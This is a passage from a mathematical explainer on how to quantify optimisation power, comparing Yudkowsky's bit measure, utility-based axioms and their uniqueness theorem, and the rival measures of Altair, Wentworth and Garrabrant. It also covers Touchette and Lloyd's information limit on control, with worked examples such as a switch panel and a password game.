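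Yudkowsky's measure suits selection better. A selection process has an explicit list of options and way of scoring them, so one can compare its output with a random pick from the list. A missile takes only one path. To say that it hit a small target, one has to imagine the other paths it might have taken, which brings back the problem of the baseline. The missile's goal also may not be written down anywhere inside it.

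Demski puts several systems on a scale. The bottle cap has no real sensors or means of acting. A thermostat has both, and corrects the deviations it senses. Plants are like very complex thermostats, and a guided missile may add a simple model of where its target is. A chess program has to play each game well as it happens, which is control, but it chooses its moves by searching through many possibilities, which is selection. Hubinger and colleagues' narrower definition of an optimiser covers only selection, so it excludes the plant as well as the cap. Demski thought it should be possible to invent a measure of "control power" that would rate caps very low and thermostats high, even if the thermostats did no searching. Bostock's measure comes close to this.

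A controller that contains a search can score very differently on selection and on control. Suppose the labels on the panel are upside down, so that "on" means off. An agent that trusts the labels searches all 1,024 settings in its model of the panel and picks the best, which scores 10 bits as selection. Because the model is wrong, the real panel ends up with every switch off, which scores 0 bits as control, even though the search itself made no errors.

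Many methods fall between selection and control. Even a search has to control its next step, since checking each option takes time. In *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* (2019), David Manheim places gradient descent, which repeatedly steps in the direction that improves the score, somewhere between the two, though nearer to selection in most applications. Manheim also saw a difficulty for Yudkowsky's measure. One optimiser may examine a small region in fine detail and miss a much better region that another finds by searching coarsely. The second is clearly more powerful, but Manheim didn't know how to capture that, because gradient descent never ranks the whole space. An observer who could rank the whole space would give the second optimiser more bits, but nobody can do that exactly for a large neural network.

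Demski came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two types of system. For example, a chess program's designer can examine its search, while its opponent only has to deal with its moves.

### Where robustness leaves doubt

Robustness separates caps and glue from thermostats and attendants, but it also includes things that few people would call optimisers. One of Flint's readers mentioned a metal bar, whose temperature evens out from almost any starting pattern. *Defining optimization* accepts such cases as boring optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class, though it still lists the bottle cap among the difficult cases. In a review of *The ground of optimization*, Vanessa Kosoy objected that if we worry about "optimization risks" in general, we have to include pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions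 from AI. Kosoy thought that what was missing was learning. An agent can steer many worlds towards its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in.

Flint's idea of retargetability also helps distinguish optimisers from constraints. A system is retargetable if a tiny change gives it a different target while leaving it just as good at reaching targets. Turning a thermostat's dial or tampering with its thermometer retargets it. No tiny change will make a ball settle halfway up the side of a valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

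Other systems seem to be optimisers but fail the test. A program can minimise some functions by solving an equation in one step, which leaves no intermediate guess to disturb. Another reader imagined a highly capable AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a particular position, and which stops caring once anyone disturbs the set. The AI's basin is the same as its target set, like the cap's, even if it would be very good at preventing people from disturbing the pieces.

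A commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap that had manufacturing arms and was determined to stay on its bottle. If nothing disturbed the bottle, this cap would do no better than an ordinary one. The difference would show only when somebody tried to unscrew it. The result of the test therefore depends on which disturbances one tries, and an intelligent opponent is a much harder test than a random knock.

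The superintelligent cap would still constrain the water and anyone trying to drink it. One thing can be both an optimiser and a constraint, because robustness concerns how the thing itself responds, while being a constraint concerns its effect on what something else can achieve. The owner of the panel could protect the last three switches with glue or with a guard. An agent that breaks the glue has permanently removed that constraint, but a guard it slips past may come back and reset the switches.

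## From rankings to utilities: what a measure cannot do all at once

The scores so far need only a ranking of outcomes. That works when somebody turns on eight switches and the panel stays that way, but many agents, like Bagiński's two in the first section, only change the odds.

A ranking can settle some cases where outcomes are uncertain. If one agent is at least as likely as another to reach each outcome or a better one, and more likely for some outcome, then it has the higher average utility under any utilities that fit the ranking. Neither of Bagiński's agents meets this condition, because one is more likely to get the top outcome (50 per cent against none) and the other is more likely to get at least the second best (99 per cent against 50).

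Yudkowsky's bits turn every rank into a number that we can average over gambles, but using them this way effectively makes them a utility function. Bagiński concluded that if we have to assess agents this way, it is doubtful what we gain by starting from a ranking. The numbers also come from the baseline, which may have nothing to do with how much the agent values each outcome.

### Three outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4

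mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel give a small example in which the bits favour the wrong agent. There are three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, and each has a baseline probability of one third. One agent always gets the middle outcome. The other gambles, and gets the best half the time and the worst half the time.

The steady agent has the higher average utility, 3 against 2. In bits, the worst outcome scores 0, the middle one log₂(3/2) = 0.58 and the best log₂ 3 = 1.58. The gambler therefore averages 0.79 bits, more than the steady agent's 0.58, even though the gambler's average utility is below the baseline's 2.33.

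Subtracting a random draw's average score, here 0.72 bits, doesn't help. The steady agent improved on the baseline but drops to −0.14, while the gambler did worse than the baseline but gets +0.07.

Averaging bits disagrees with averaging utilities because the two scales space the outcomes differently. The middle outcome is 37 per cent of the way from the worst to the best in bits, but 75 per cent in utility. If the baseline instead gave the worst outcome a probability of 7/8 and each of the others 1/16, the three scores would be exactly 0, 3 and 4 bits, and the two averages would agree. But that would be a coincidence, since the baseline is supposed to describe what happens without the agent.

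Alex Altair had complained about the lost distances in a 2012 post, *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*. Suppose two processes achieve the same utility, and the baseline chance of doing at least as well is the same for both, but one process missed far better outcomes than the other did. It seems less impressive, yet both get the same number of bits.

### Six requirements

A measure that takes utilities into account could avoid these results, and mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel formally set out six properties they would want it to have. The measure is a function OP(b, a, u), where b is the baseline distribution, a is the distribution over outcomes that the agent achieves, and u is the agent's utility function. E_a[u] is the average utility the agent achieves.

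1. Continuity: a small change in b, a or u changes the score only slightly. Yudkowsky's measure fails here. If the middle outcome in the example is worth 3.999, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits. If it is worth 4, the two outcomes tie and the score falls to 0.58.
2. Invariance under positive scaling: OP(b, a, αu) = OP(b, a, u) for every α > 0.
3. Invariance under translation: OP(b, a, u + β) = OP(b, a, u) for every number β. Both invariances are there because rescaled or shifted utilities describe the same preferences, so the score shouldn't depend on which version somebody happened to write down.
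4. Zero for unchanged expected utility: OP(b, a, u) = 0 whenever E_a[u] = E_b[u]. An agent that leaves things no better on average gets no credit.
5. Strict monotonicity: if E_a[u] > E_c[u], then OP(b, a, u) > OP(b, c, u). Together with the requirement of zero, this makes improvements positive and deteriorations negative.
6. Convex-linearity: OP(b, λa + (1 − λ)c, u) = λOP(b, a, u) + (1 − λ)OP(b, c, u) for λ between 0 and 1. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between two actions, its score is the average of their scores. This holds exactly when each single outcome has its own score and the total is their average, just as entropy is the average information content of single outcomes.

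They also wanted the measure to be "interesting and not weird", which they didn't try to formalise. A weird measure would change drastically when somebody adds an outcome that can't happen. An interesting one would lead to insights that are hard to reach by thinking about expected utility directly.

One reader questioned the fourth and fifth requirements. Suppose you want to maximise your income, and your options include taking a menial job and successfully robbing someone at gunpoint. If the job pays more, monotonicity gives it the higher score, although the robbery may be much harder. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel thought it reasonable to measure difficulty instead, but defended giving credit only for useful optimisation, because a difficult robbery that you don't enjoy and that earns you little isn't much of an achievement by your own standards. They would consider dropping these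 two requirements, but not the invariances, if somebody had a clear idea of what should replace them.

The list also needs an exception for utility functions that give every outcome the same value, because the requirements are inconsistent without it. If you keep halving an agent's utilities, its score stays the same under the second requirement, but the utilities approach complete indifference, where the score is zero under the fourth. A positive score would have to jump to zero in the limit, which would violate continuity.

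### Why only expected utility is left

The six requirements together leave almost no freedom in choosing the score, mostly because of convex-linearity. With a finite number of outcomes, any distribution is a mixture of certainties, so the score must be the average of f(x), the score for getting outcome x for certain: OP(b, a, u) = E_a[f].

Next, f must have the same spacing as u. In the example, getting the middle outcome for certain has an average utility of 3, and so does a gamble with a 3/4 chance of the best outcome and a 1/4 chance of the worst. Suppose the certain outcome scored higher than this gamble. Raising the chance of the best outcome very slightly above 3/4 would give the gamble a higher average utility than the certain outcome, but it would still have a lower score, which breaks monotonicity. The same argument works the other way round, so the two scores must be equal:

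f(middle) = ¾ f(best) + ¼ f(worst).

That puts the middle outcome three quarters of the way up in f, just as it is in u. We can compare every other outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst in the same way, so f(x) = k·u(x) + m for some constants k > 0 and m. The original proof gets this step directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which links consistent choices between gambles to utility functions.

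The fourth requirement determines m. An agent that achieves exactly the baseline leaves expected utility unchanged, so the average of f under the baseline must be zero, which gives f(x) = k(u(x) − E_b[u]). The two invariances then require k to halve whenever all the utilities double. Writing s for 1/k, the measure must be

OP(b, a, u) = (E_a[u] − E_b[u]) / s(b, u),

where s is a positive unit of utility. It doubles when every utility doubles, and it stays the same when somebody adds a constant to all of them. Conversely, any formula of this kind satisfies all six requirements, as long as s varies continuously.

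So the measure can only be the gain in expected utility, in some unit. Bits in Yudkowsky's sense don't fit, because differences in the logarithm of a baseline probability generally aren't proportional to differences in utility. The theorem doesn't fix the unit, which may depend on both the baseline and the utilities. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore call the theorem only moderately strong evidence that nothing interesting can meet all six requirements.

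The paper's example of a unit is the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. This works only if the first outcome is always better than the second, so the gap between the best and worst outcomes is a safer unit. In the three-outcome example, that gap is 4, and the steady agent scores 0.67/4 = 0.17.

Readers had already suggested other units. In the comments on Altair's 2012 post, AlexMennen proposed dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suggested the standard deviation of utility under the baseline, or the distance from the baseline's average to the best possible utility. The steady agent scores 0.39 in baseline standard deviations and 0.40 as a share of the distance to the best. A few months before the theorem, the same commenter also recommended giving up on bits if the measure was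 to use utilities.

These units give very different scores when success is rare. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0, and an agent always succeeds. If the baseline chance of success is one half, the agent scores 0.5 by the gap between best and worst, and 1 by either of the other two units. If the baseline chance is one in a million, it scores about 1 by the gap, 1 by the distance to the best and about 1,000 in standard deviations. Only the score in standard deviations rises much as success becomes rarer. It grows with the square root of the improbability, whereas Yudkowsky's score rises from 1 bit to 20.

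If two agents share a goal and a baseline, the choice of unit can't affect which one does better, because monotonicity already fixes their order. The choice matters when comparing agents with different goals, but it isn't clear that such comparisons make sense. Another commenter imagined two agents that are identical except for their utility functions, which give one an easy task and the other an impossible one, and asked whether the measure should rate them as equals or give more credit to the one that reaches its goal. The reply was that the agent with the easy task probably does have more optimisation power. That answer is defensible if the measure concerns results, but measuring the quality of the agents themselves requires a different measure.

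### Giving up a requirement

Yudkowsky's measure keeps convex-linearity and both invariances because it depends only on the ranking, but it gives up continuity, the zero and monotonicity. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried to repair it with utilities. Its method measures every utility relative to the worst outcome's, then calculates the share of the baseline's expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share.

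In the example, the middle outcome contributes 3/3 to the baseline average and the best contributes 4/3, so the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits. The worst outcome contributes zero, so the middle and best outcomes together account for the whole total, and the middle outcome scores zero bits. It would still score zero if it were worth 3.99, although the proposal was meant to give the second-best of three outcomes a higher score when it is nearly as good as the best.

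The measure also depends on outcomes that can't happen. Suppose we add a catastrophe with a utility of −100 and a probability of zero, whether or not the agent is present. Measured from this new minimum, the original outcomes are worth 100, 103 and 104, so the best one accounts for only about a third of the total, and its score nearly doubles to 1.56 bits. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel say that this effect can make the score arbitrarily small, but under their formula, worse catastrophes move it closer to Yudkowsky's score of 1.58. Their objection still holds, because an impossible event shouldn't change the score at all.

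Altair's 2012 proposal gives up translation invariance, so adding a constant to the utility function changes the measure. Altair wanted a measure of optimisation at each moment, with the same sign as the rate of change of expected utility. He also wanted constant optimisation power to produce exponential growth in expected utility, because optimisers tend to improve their own ability to optimise. Dividing the rate of change by expected utility meets the second condition, but the result is positive when expected utility is negative and falling. Altair therefore divided by the absolute value, giving OP = (dE[u]/dt) / |E[u]|.

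This depends on where zero is. In the version that compares an agent with a baseline, (E_a[u] − E_b[u]) / |E_b[u]|, the steady agent scores 0.29. Adding 1 to every utility lowers the score to 0.20, while subtracting 2 instead raises it to 2. Altair suggested that utility might have a natural zero, the state of having no resources, since something with no resources can't do anything. A reader answered that this confuses how good the world is now with the means of improving it later. That seems right, because someone who spends their last resources on achieving everything they wanted hasn't ended up with zero utility. The same reader also saw no reason to require exponential growth, and thought that such growth should take increasing optimisation power.

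### Utilities as code lengths

A third approach derives bits directly from utilities. John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021) starts from the fact that an efficient code gives short descriptions to states that are likely under a model. Suppose a model assigns high probability to there being a house on a plot of land. A code built for that model describes a finished house briefly and a pile of lumber at length, so building the house shortens the description of the plot.

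Any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes corresponds to such a model, in which each outcome x has probability proportional to 2^(αu(x)), where α is any positive number. Describing x then takes −αu(x) bits plus a constant, so maximising expected utility is the same as minimising the average description length.

With α = 1, the three outcomes in the example get probabilities of 1/25, 8/25 and 16/25, and their descriptions take 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits. The steady agent's result takes 1.64 bits to describe. The gambler's takes 2.64 bits on average, one bit more, because its average utility is one unit lower. Wentworth splits the average length into the entropy of the result and its KL divergence from the model. The divergence is 1.64 bits for both agents, so the gambler's extra bit is all entropy. If the entropy is fixed, an agent that maximises utility makes the world resemble the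 model as closely as possible.

But these bits don't give utilities an absolute scale. Doubling every utility doubles the number of bits saved, so this measure isn't invariant under scaling. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the extra bits one action earns over another equal the extra units of utility. Wentworth told a reader that a change in utility can be called large or small only relative to other changes, whereas an amount of compression can be called large or small on its own. That holds when compression means shrinking a set of equally likely states, but it doesn't hold for these code lengths because, as the original post acknowledges, α is a free choice.

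A commenter suggested that real systems might supply the missing scale. Many choose better options more often than worse ones without always choosing the best, and how strongly they favour better options would show how large a difference must be to affect their choices noticeably. The Boltzmann optimiser in the first section behaves this way, and its parameter k is the missing scale. But k describes how a particular agent chooses, so using it would make the score depend on the agent's strength as well as its results.

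Ortega and Braun (2009), in *A conversion between utility and information*, had reached a similar equivalence from the other direction. They required rewards to be real-valued, additive, and higher for more probable events. Additivity means, for example, that the reward for coffee and a croissant must equal the reward for the coffee plus the reward for the croissant given that you have had the coffee. They proved that the reward must then be k log P, where P is the event's probability and k > 0 only sets the unit. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) restates these conditions in terms of gains, so that only differences in utility matter.

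Their approach needs no baseline, but it infers a system's desires from its behaviour, treating whatever the system makes probable as desirable to the system. An agent that keeps trying to turn on all ten switches but reliably turns them off would count as wanting them off.

### The least disturbance that would do as well

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed keeping the first five requirements and giving up convex-linearity. His measure begins with disturbance, meaning how far an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The score is the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would achieve at least as high an expected utility as the agent did. With KL divergence as the measure of disturbance,

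OP⁺(b, a, u) = min D(b‖c), over all distributions c with E_c[u] ≥ E_a[u].

Taking the minimum means that an agent gets no credit for changing the probabilities more than it needed to. The steady agent changes them drastically by ruling out both the best and the worst outcomes. But chances of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2 for the worst, middle and best outcomes also give an average of 3, and are much closer to the baseline. No smaller change does as well, so the steady agent scores only 0.14 bits.

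With only two outcomes there is no motion to waste. Suppose a fair coin decides between success and failure, and an agent raises the chance of success to 90 per cent. The score is

½ log₂(0.5/0.9) + ½ log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

The order of the two distributions matters a great deal as success approaches certainty.

| Chance of success | D(baseline‖result), bits | D(result‖baseline), bits |
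|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.92 |
| 99.9% | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |

Garrabrant's measure uses the middle column. If the agent always succeeds, failure has a probability of 0 in the result and 1/2 in the baseline, so the second term, ½ log₂(0.5/0), is infinite. An agent that makes a coin land heads every time would score infinitely more than one that succeeds 999,999 times in a million. The last column gives 1 bit for certain success, the same as Yudkowsky's measure. Ortega and Braun's later paper, *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), uses the last column's order for the cost of changing a system's behaviour, and treats the changed system as a trade-off between utility and this cost.

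The order in the formula also causes a problem when the impossible outcome is very good instead of catastrophic. Suppose there is a jackpot worth 1,000 that never happens under the baseline or with the agent, while success is still worth 1 and failure 0. The agent that succeeds 90 per cent of the time has an expected utility of 0.9. Leaving the coin fair and giving the jackpot a chance of 0.04 per cent would do as well, and D(b‖c) for that change is about 0.0006 bits, so the agent's score falls from 0.74 bits to almost nothing. Swapping the order would prevent this, because the divergence would then be infinite for any change that made an impossible outcome possible. With KL divergence in this order, the measure does seem weird by the standard of mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, who thought it interesting and "not obviously weird".

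For agents that make things worse, they add a negative half to the measure, whose size is the smallest disturbance that would bring the result back up to the baseline's expected utility. An agent that accidentally lowers the coin's chance of success to 10 per cent scores −0.53 bits. If the agent was trying to make things worse, they suggest instead measuring the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would do at least as much damage, which is 0.74 bits. The measured size of the same change therefore depends on whether the agent intended the harm.

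Without convex-linearity, single outcomes no longer have their own scores. An agent that raises the chance of success to 70 per cent scores 0.13 bits, and one that raises it to 90 per cent scores 0.74. An agent that tosses a coin between these two policies succeeds 80 per cent of the time and scores 0.32, rather than the average of the two scores, 0.43. An observer who sees the panel end up at rank 4 once can calculate Yudkowsky's score from that outcome, but needs to know how often the agent reaches each rank to calculate Garrabrant's.

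The measures give quite different accounts of the two agents in the three-outcome example:

| Measure | Requirements it gives up | Steady agent | Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | Continuity, zero, monotonicity | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Utility-weighted | Continuity, zero, monotonicity | 0 | 0.40 |
| Altair's, 2012 | Translation | 0.29 | −0.14 |
| Wentworth's, bits saved from baseline (α = 1) | Scaling | 0.67 | −0.33 |
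| Garrabrant's | Convex-linearity | 0.14 | −0.02 |

Only the last three put the steady agent ahead and recognise that the gambler made things worse.

### Does optimisation need utilities?

Altair later came to think that the search for a utility-based measure had confused optimisation with agency. If optimisation is just a system's state moving up an ordering, as he defined it in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, it doesn't require utilities, but agents need them to choose between actions with uncertain results. Suppose five states run from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent in state C must choose between a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of B and a 70 per cent chance of D, and another with a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of E. It can't decide without some idea of how much better E is than D. Neither gradient descent, which just follows the slope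 downwards, nor natural selection ever faces such a choice.

Another participant replied that, on this view, the supposed deficiency of Yudkowsky's definition might not be so serious, and began to sketch versions of entropy, KL divergence and mutual information that use only a ranking. Others were less convinced. One pointed out that gradient descent can be described as minimising a utility locally. Another imagined a ball that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one, and wondered whether those frequencies could serve as weights, much like utilities.

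Altair's distinction works well in his setting, where the system is deterministic and follows a single path. The path either rises in the ordering or doesn't, so the observer never has to average anything. The distinction helps less with an agent whose results vary. If the five states are equally likely by default, the first of Altair's gambles averages 1.02 bits and the second 1.39. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the two gambles have the same expected utility. With a uniform baseline, the gaps in bits widen towards the top of the ranking, so averaging them favours long shots. Anyone who reports an average of bits is therefore taking a position on risk, even if they never mention utilities.

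### Several steps in a row

One of Shannon's requirements was that the information from independent events should add. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel left the corresponding requirement for optimisation to others, and thought it the most promising direction. One version they mention concerns successive steps. Moving from distribution b to c by way of a should score the same as moving there directly:

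OP(b, c, u) = OP(b, a, u) + OP(a, c, u).

Adding this to the six requirements would remove much of the freedom their theorem leaves. The first two terms measure gains in the unit s(b, u), but the last uses s(a, u), because its baseline is a. The equation can hold for every c only if the two units are equal, so the unit can't depend on the baseline. That excludes the standard deviation and the distance to the best outcome, but allows the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

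Garrabrant's measure fails this test. Raising a fair coin's chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent scores 0.74 bits, and raising it from 90 to 99 per cent scores another 0.21, for a total of 0.95. Going straight from 50 to 99 per cent scores 2.33 bits.

Adding scores across separate problems is harder still. Suppose an agent has two independent goals and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for each. By the second requirement, multiplying the first goal's utilities by a million changes neither separate score. But what the agent achieves on the second goal now adds almost nothing in the combined problem. The combined score therefore can't always equal the sum of the separate ones, because utilities for different goals have no common scale until somebody chooses one. Yudkowsky's bits do add if success means doing at least as well on each problem, but only because they ignore how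 much each problem matters.

Altair's difference between two states' scores does add up over successive steps, as long as the baseline stays fixed. On the panel, moving from rank 32 to rank 16 gains 1 bit and moving from there to rank 4 gains 2 more, for the same total of 3 bits as moving directly from 32 to 4. His draft *The optimization toolbox* reserves "optimisation power" for bits gained per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, and suggests plotting the score over a whole trajectory. A curve that falls before rising steeply might indicate an agent that accepts worse states now to reach better ones later.

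*Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* proposes a similar quantity and calls it "work". Work is the entropy of the set of configurations at least as good as the starting one, minus the entropy of the set at least as good as the final one. For equally likely settings, this gives the same 3 bits. Both proposals still rely on a ranking, so they have the same trouble with gambles.

Ortega and Braun's rewards add over sequences by construction. Because the total for a long sequence usually grows without limit, they use the average per step. They show that the expected reward of an agent interacting with an environment is minus the sum of three quantities: the randomness of the agent's actions, the randomness of the environment, and the KL divergence between the environment's behaviour and the agent's predictions of it. In one of their examples, an agent learns to predict a coin that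 lands heads 90 per cent of the time. It starts by expecting heads half the time, and its prediction errors reduce its expected reward by 0.53 bits per toss. This loss shrinks to zero as the agent learns, but the loss from the coin's own entropy remains at 0.47 bits per toss.

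## What an optimiser can see and do limits its bits

Suppose coin flips have set the panel's ten switches and a cover hides them. As before, flipping a switch without seeing it leaves the chance that it is on at one half. If the cover hides only three switches, someone can set the other seven correctly and remove 7 bits of uncertainty. If the panel also has a button marked "all on", they can remove all 10 bits without seeing any of the switches.

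One theorem covers all of these cases. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved that the entropy a controller removes from a system satisfies

ΔH ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; A).

Here X is the state of the system before the controller acts, Y is the state afterwards, and A is the action. ΔH is H(X) − H(Y), the entropy removed. I(X; A) is the mutual information between the action and the initial state, or how much you could learn about that state by observing the action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a blind policy chooses without any information about the current state, for instance by always doing the same thing or by tossing a coin. ΔH_blind is the most entropy that any blind policy could remove. Engineers call blind control "open-loop" and control that uses information about the state "closed-loop".

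With flipping alone, ΔH_blind is 0, so every bit removed must come from seeing the switches. With the button, ΔH_blind is 10 and seeing adds nothing. The blind term therefore depends on the surroundings (which actions are available and what they do), while the information term depends on what the controller has found out. For example, earplugs reduce noise without any information about it, while noise-cancelling headphones have to pick up the incoming sound before they can cancel it.

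The proof is short. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), start by grouping the occasions on which the controller took a particular action, a. On those occasions the initial state has some distribution of its own, with entropy H(X|a). A blind policy that always took action a would do exactly the same to that distribution, so the action can't remove more than ΔH_blind from it. Averaging over all the actions gives H(Y|A) ≥ H(X|A) − ΔH_blind. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the result, so H(Y) is at least H(Y|A). Substituting this gives

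H(X) − H(Y) ≤ ΔH_blind + H(X) − H(X|A),

and H(X) − H(X|A) is the mutual information.

A controller may fall short of the limit the theorem sets. Suppose a fair coin sets a single switch, and the faulty gauge reads it correctly three times in four. Someone who flips the switch whenever the gauge shows "off" leaves it on three times in four. This removes 0.19 bits of entropy, exactly the information the gauge provides. But if the switch starts on nine times in ten, following the gauge still leaves it on only three times in four. Its entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 0.81, even though the action carries 0.07 bits of information about the initial position.

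ΔH_blind can also be negative, when the surroundings keep adding uncertainty whatever the controller does. Touchette and Lloyd's example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x with rx(1 − x) and behaves chaotically for some values of r. At r = 3.7825, a small uncertainty about x grows by an average of about 0.59 bits per step. A controller that can only adjust r slightly therefore needs about 0.59 bits of new information at every step to keep x near a fixed point. In Touchette and Lloyd's simulations, a controller came close to this theoretical limit when its sensor measured which small interval x was in, but did noticeably worse when the sensor had random noise instead.

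*Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions a similar result for the entropy of physical systems under repeated feedback. Information from successive observations isn't simply additive, because a later observation may repeat information the controller already has.

### The string game

*Proof Explained*, a recent guide to the theorem, works through a game in which a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random. The player then enters a string. If the two match, the output is 00000; otherwise, it is the computer's string. The player tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

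A blind player should enter any string except 00000, say 11111. The output is then 00000 in two cases out of 32, when the computer picked either 00000 or 11111, and each of the other 30 outputs has a probability of 1/32. The entropy is

(2/32) × 4 + (30/32) × 5 = 4.94 bits,

barely less than the original 5. A player who can see the first few bits should copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

| Bits seen | Chance of 00000 | Output entropy | Entropy removed | Theorem's limit |
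|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/32 | 4.94 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 1 | 3/32 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 2 | 5/32 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 3 |
| 3 | 9/32 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 4 |
| 4 | 17/32 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

The limits are loose because ΔH_blind is a maximum over all starting distributions, not just the actual one. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a blind player who entered 11111 would always get 00000 and remove 1 bit. No blind policy can remove more from any starting distribution, so ΔH_blind is 1 bit. A blind player facing all 32 strings, however, removes only 0.06 bits.

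The theorem limits the total entropy reduction, but a single additional bit of information can reduce entropy by more than one bit. In the table, seeing the fifth bit lowers the output entropy by 2.83 bits, more than the first four together. The the common summary of the theorem, that each bit of information reduces entropy by at most one bit, is therefore wrong when applied to each successive bit.

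The inequality can fail if we compare the controller with a blind policy facing the same starting distribution. Suppose a wrong guess now makes the output a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks one of two strings with equal probability. A player who knows which one it picked always gets 00000 and removes 1 bit. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.48. One bit of information therefore makes a difference of 3.48 bits between the two players. The theorem still holds because it uses the best blind result from any starting distribution. In this version of the game, that is 0 bits, which a blind player achieves when the computer always picks the same string. The limit is then 0 + 1 = 1 bit, which is what the sighted player removes.

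One can also use the theorem to infer from the results how much a policy must have observed. Someone who sees 2.17 bits of entropy disappear in the original game can conclude that the player's action carried at least 1.17 bits about the computer's string, though the true figure is 4. *Proof Explained* suggests changing the starting distribution to get a better estimate. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, the same player always matches them and removes all 4 bits of entropy, which implies at least 3 bits of information. An observer who can also see the player's actions can get a similar estimate from the original game, about 3.06 bits, by using H(Y|A) in place of H(Y), but someone who can see all the actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

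### What the outcome reveals about the goal

Wentworth asked how many bits of optimisation a system can gain from one bit of observation, using a different measure from Touchette and Lloyd's. In his setup, the system receives a random goal, G, and chooses its action using both the goal and whatever it observes. The bits of optimisation are the mutual information between the goal and the outcome, I(G; Y), under the policy that maximises it. This measures how much someone could learn about the goal by looking only at the outcome.

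The simplest example uses an exclusive-or, which gives 0 if two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The outcome is the exclusive-or of the system's action and a coin toss. If the system can't see the coin, the outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the system does, so it gives 0 bits of information about the goal. If the system can see the coin, it can match the coin to get 0 or choose the opposite to get 1. The outcome then reveals which one the system was asked for, so observing one bit has gained it one bit of optimisation. This example is equivalent to the hidden switch, and the two measures agree on it.

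Wentworth conjectured that N bits of observation could never add more than N bits of optimisation. A counterexample showed that this is false. In it, a system submits a million-bit message along with a guess at a random 50-bit password. If the guess is right, the outcome is the message, and otherwise it is all zeros. A system that hasn't seen the password has about a one in 10¹⁵ chance of guessing it, so the outcome carries about a billionth of a bit about the goal. Observing the password's 50 bits raises this to a million bits.

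Each bit of the password that the system learns doubles its chance of guessing the rest, so most of the gain comes from the last few bits. If it knows 30 of the 50 bits, it averages about one bit of optimisation. With 40 it averages about a thousand, and with 49 half a million.

This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, because entropy reduction measures how predictable the result is, while Wentworth's measure concerns how many different results the system can produce on request. Suppose the outcome appears on a display that starts in a random state. A blind system can submit a message of all zeros, which clears the display whether or not it guesses the password correctly. This removes a million bits of entropy, so ΔH_blind in the theorem is already a million. Knowing the password doesn't make the display any more predictable, but it lets the system choose which of 2^1,000,000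 messages to show.

The password also works only because somebody built the lock, just as the village idiot's password was useful only because the fortune already existed. Counting knowledge of how the lock works as well as the password doesn't turn the conjecture into a firm limit either, because regular rules have short descriptions. In a toy world made of a long tape of bits, a rule that compares two bits and, if they match, swaps two others has to specify four addresses. Written out in full, a rule for moving a million bits would be far longer than a million bits, but a regular rule can be as short as "swap these two blocks".

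The goal can affect the outcome only through the system's actions, so I(G; Y) can't exceed the number of bits in the action, here 1,000,050. If a system can only press one of two buttons, the outcome can reveal at most one bit about its goal, even if one of the buttons opens a thousand doors.

### Bits lost over a distance

Most optimisers affect their targets through a series of intermediate steps. Wentworth proved that bits of optimisation can be lost but not gained along the way. For this result, he measured bits as the KL divergence between what happens with the optimiser and what would happen under a baseline.

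Suppose the optimiser's direct output affects a second variable, which affects a third, and so on, and that everything after the optimiser works the same way with or without it. Each stage can then preserve or reduce the difference the optimiser made, but can't increase it. The proof uses the joint divergence of two neighbouring stages. Since the later stage depends on the earlier one in the same way with or without the optimiser, the joint divergence equals the divergence at the earlier stage. It also equals the divergence at the later stage plus a term that can't be negative, so the later divergence can't be larger than the earlier one. This result is standard in information theory and is related to the second law of thermodynamics.

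For example, suppose somebody sends the panel ten "on" commands by radio, and the baseline is ten random commands. The commands are worth 10 bits. If the radio link delivers each command correctly three times in four and reverses it otherwise, the switches receive 1.9 bits. If the commands pass through two such links, the switches receive less than half a bit.

A computer game with 10,000 on-off inputs per second would accept 36 million bits of input in an hour. If the baseline is random button-pressing, no player can reliably cause an outcome whose probability under that baseline is below 2^−36,000,000. But if the baseline is no input, which is what the game normally receives when a player walks away from the keyboard, pressing even one key has infinite divergence and the theorem no longer sets any limit.

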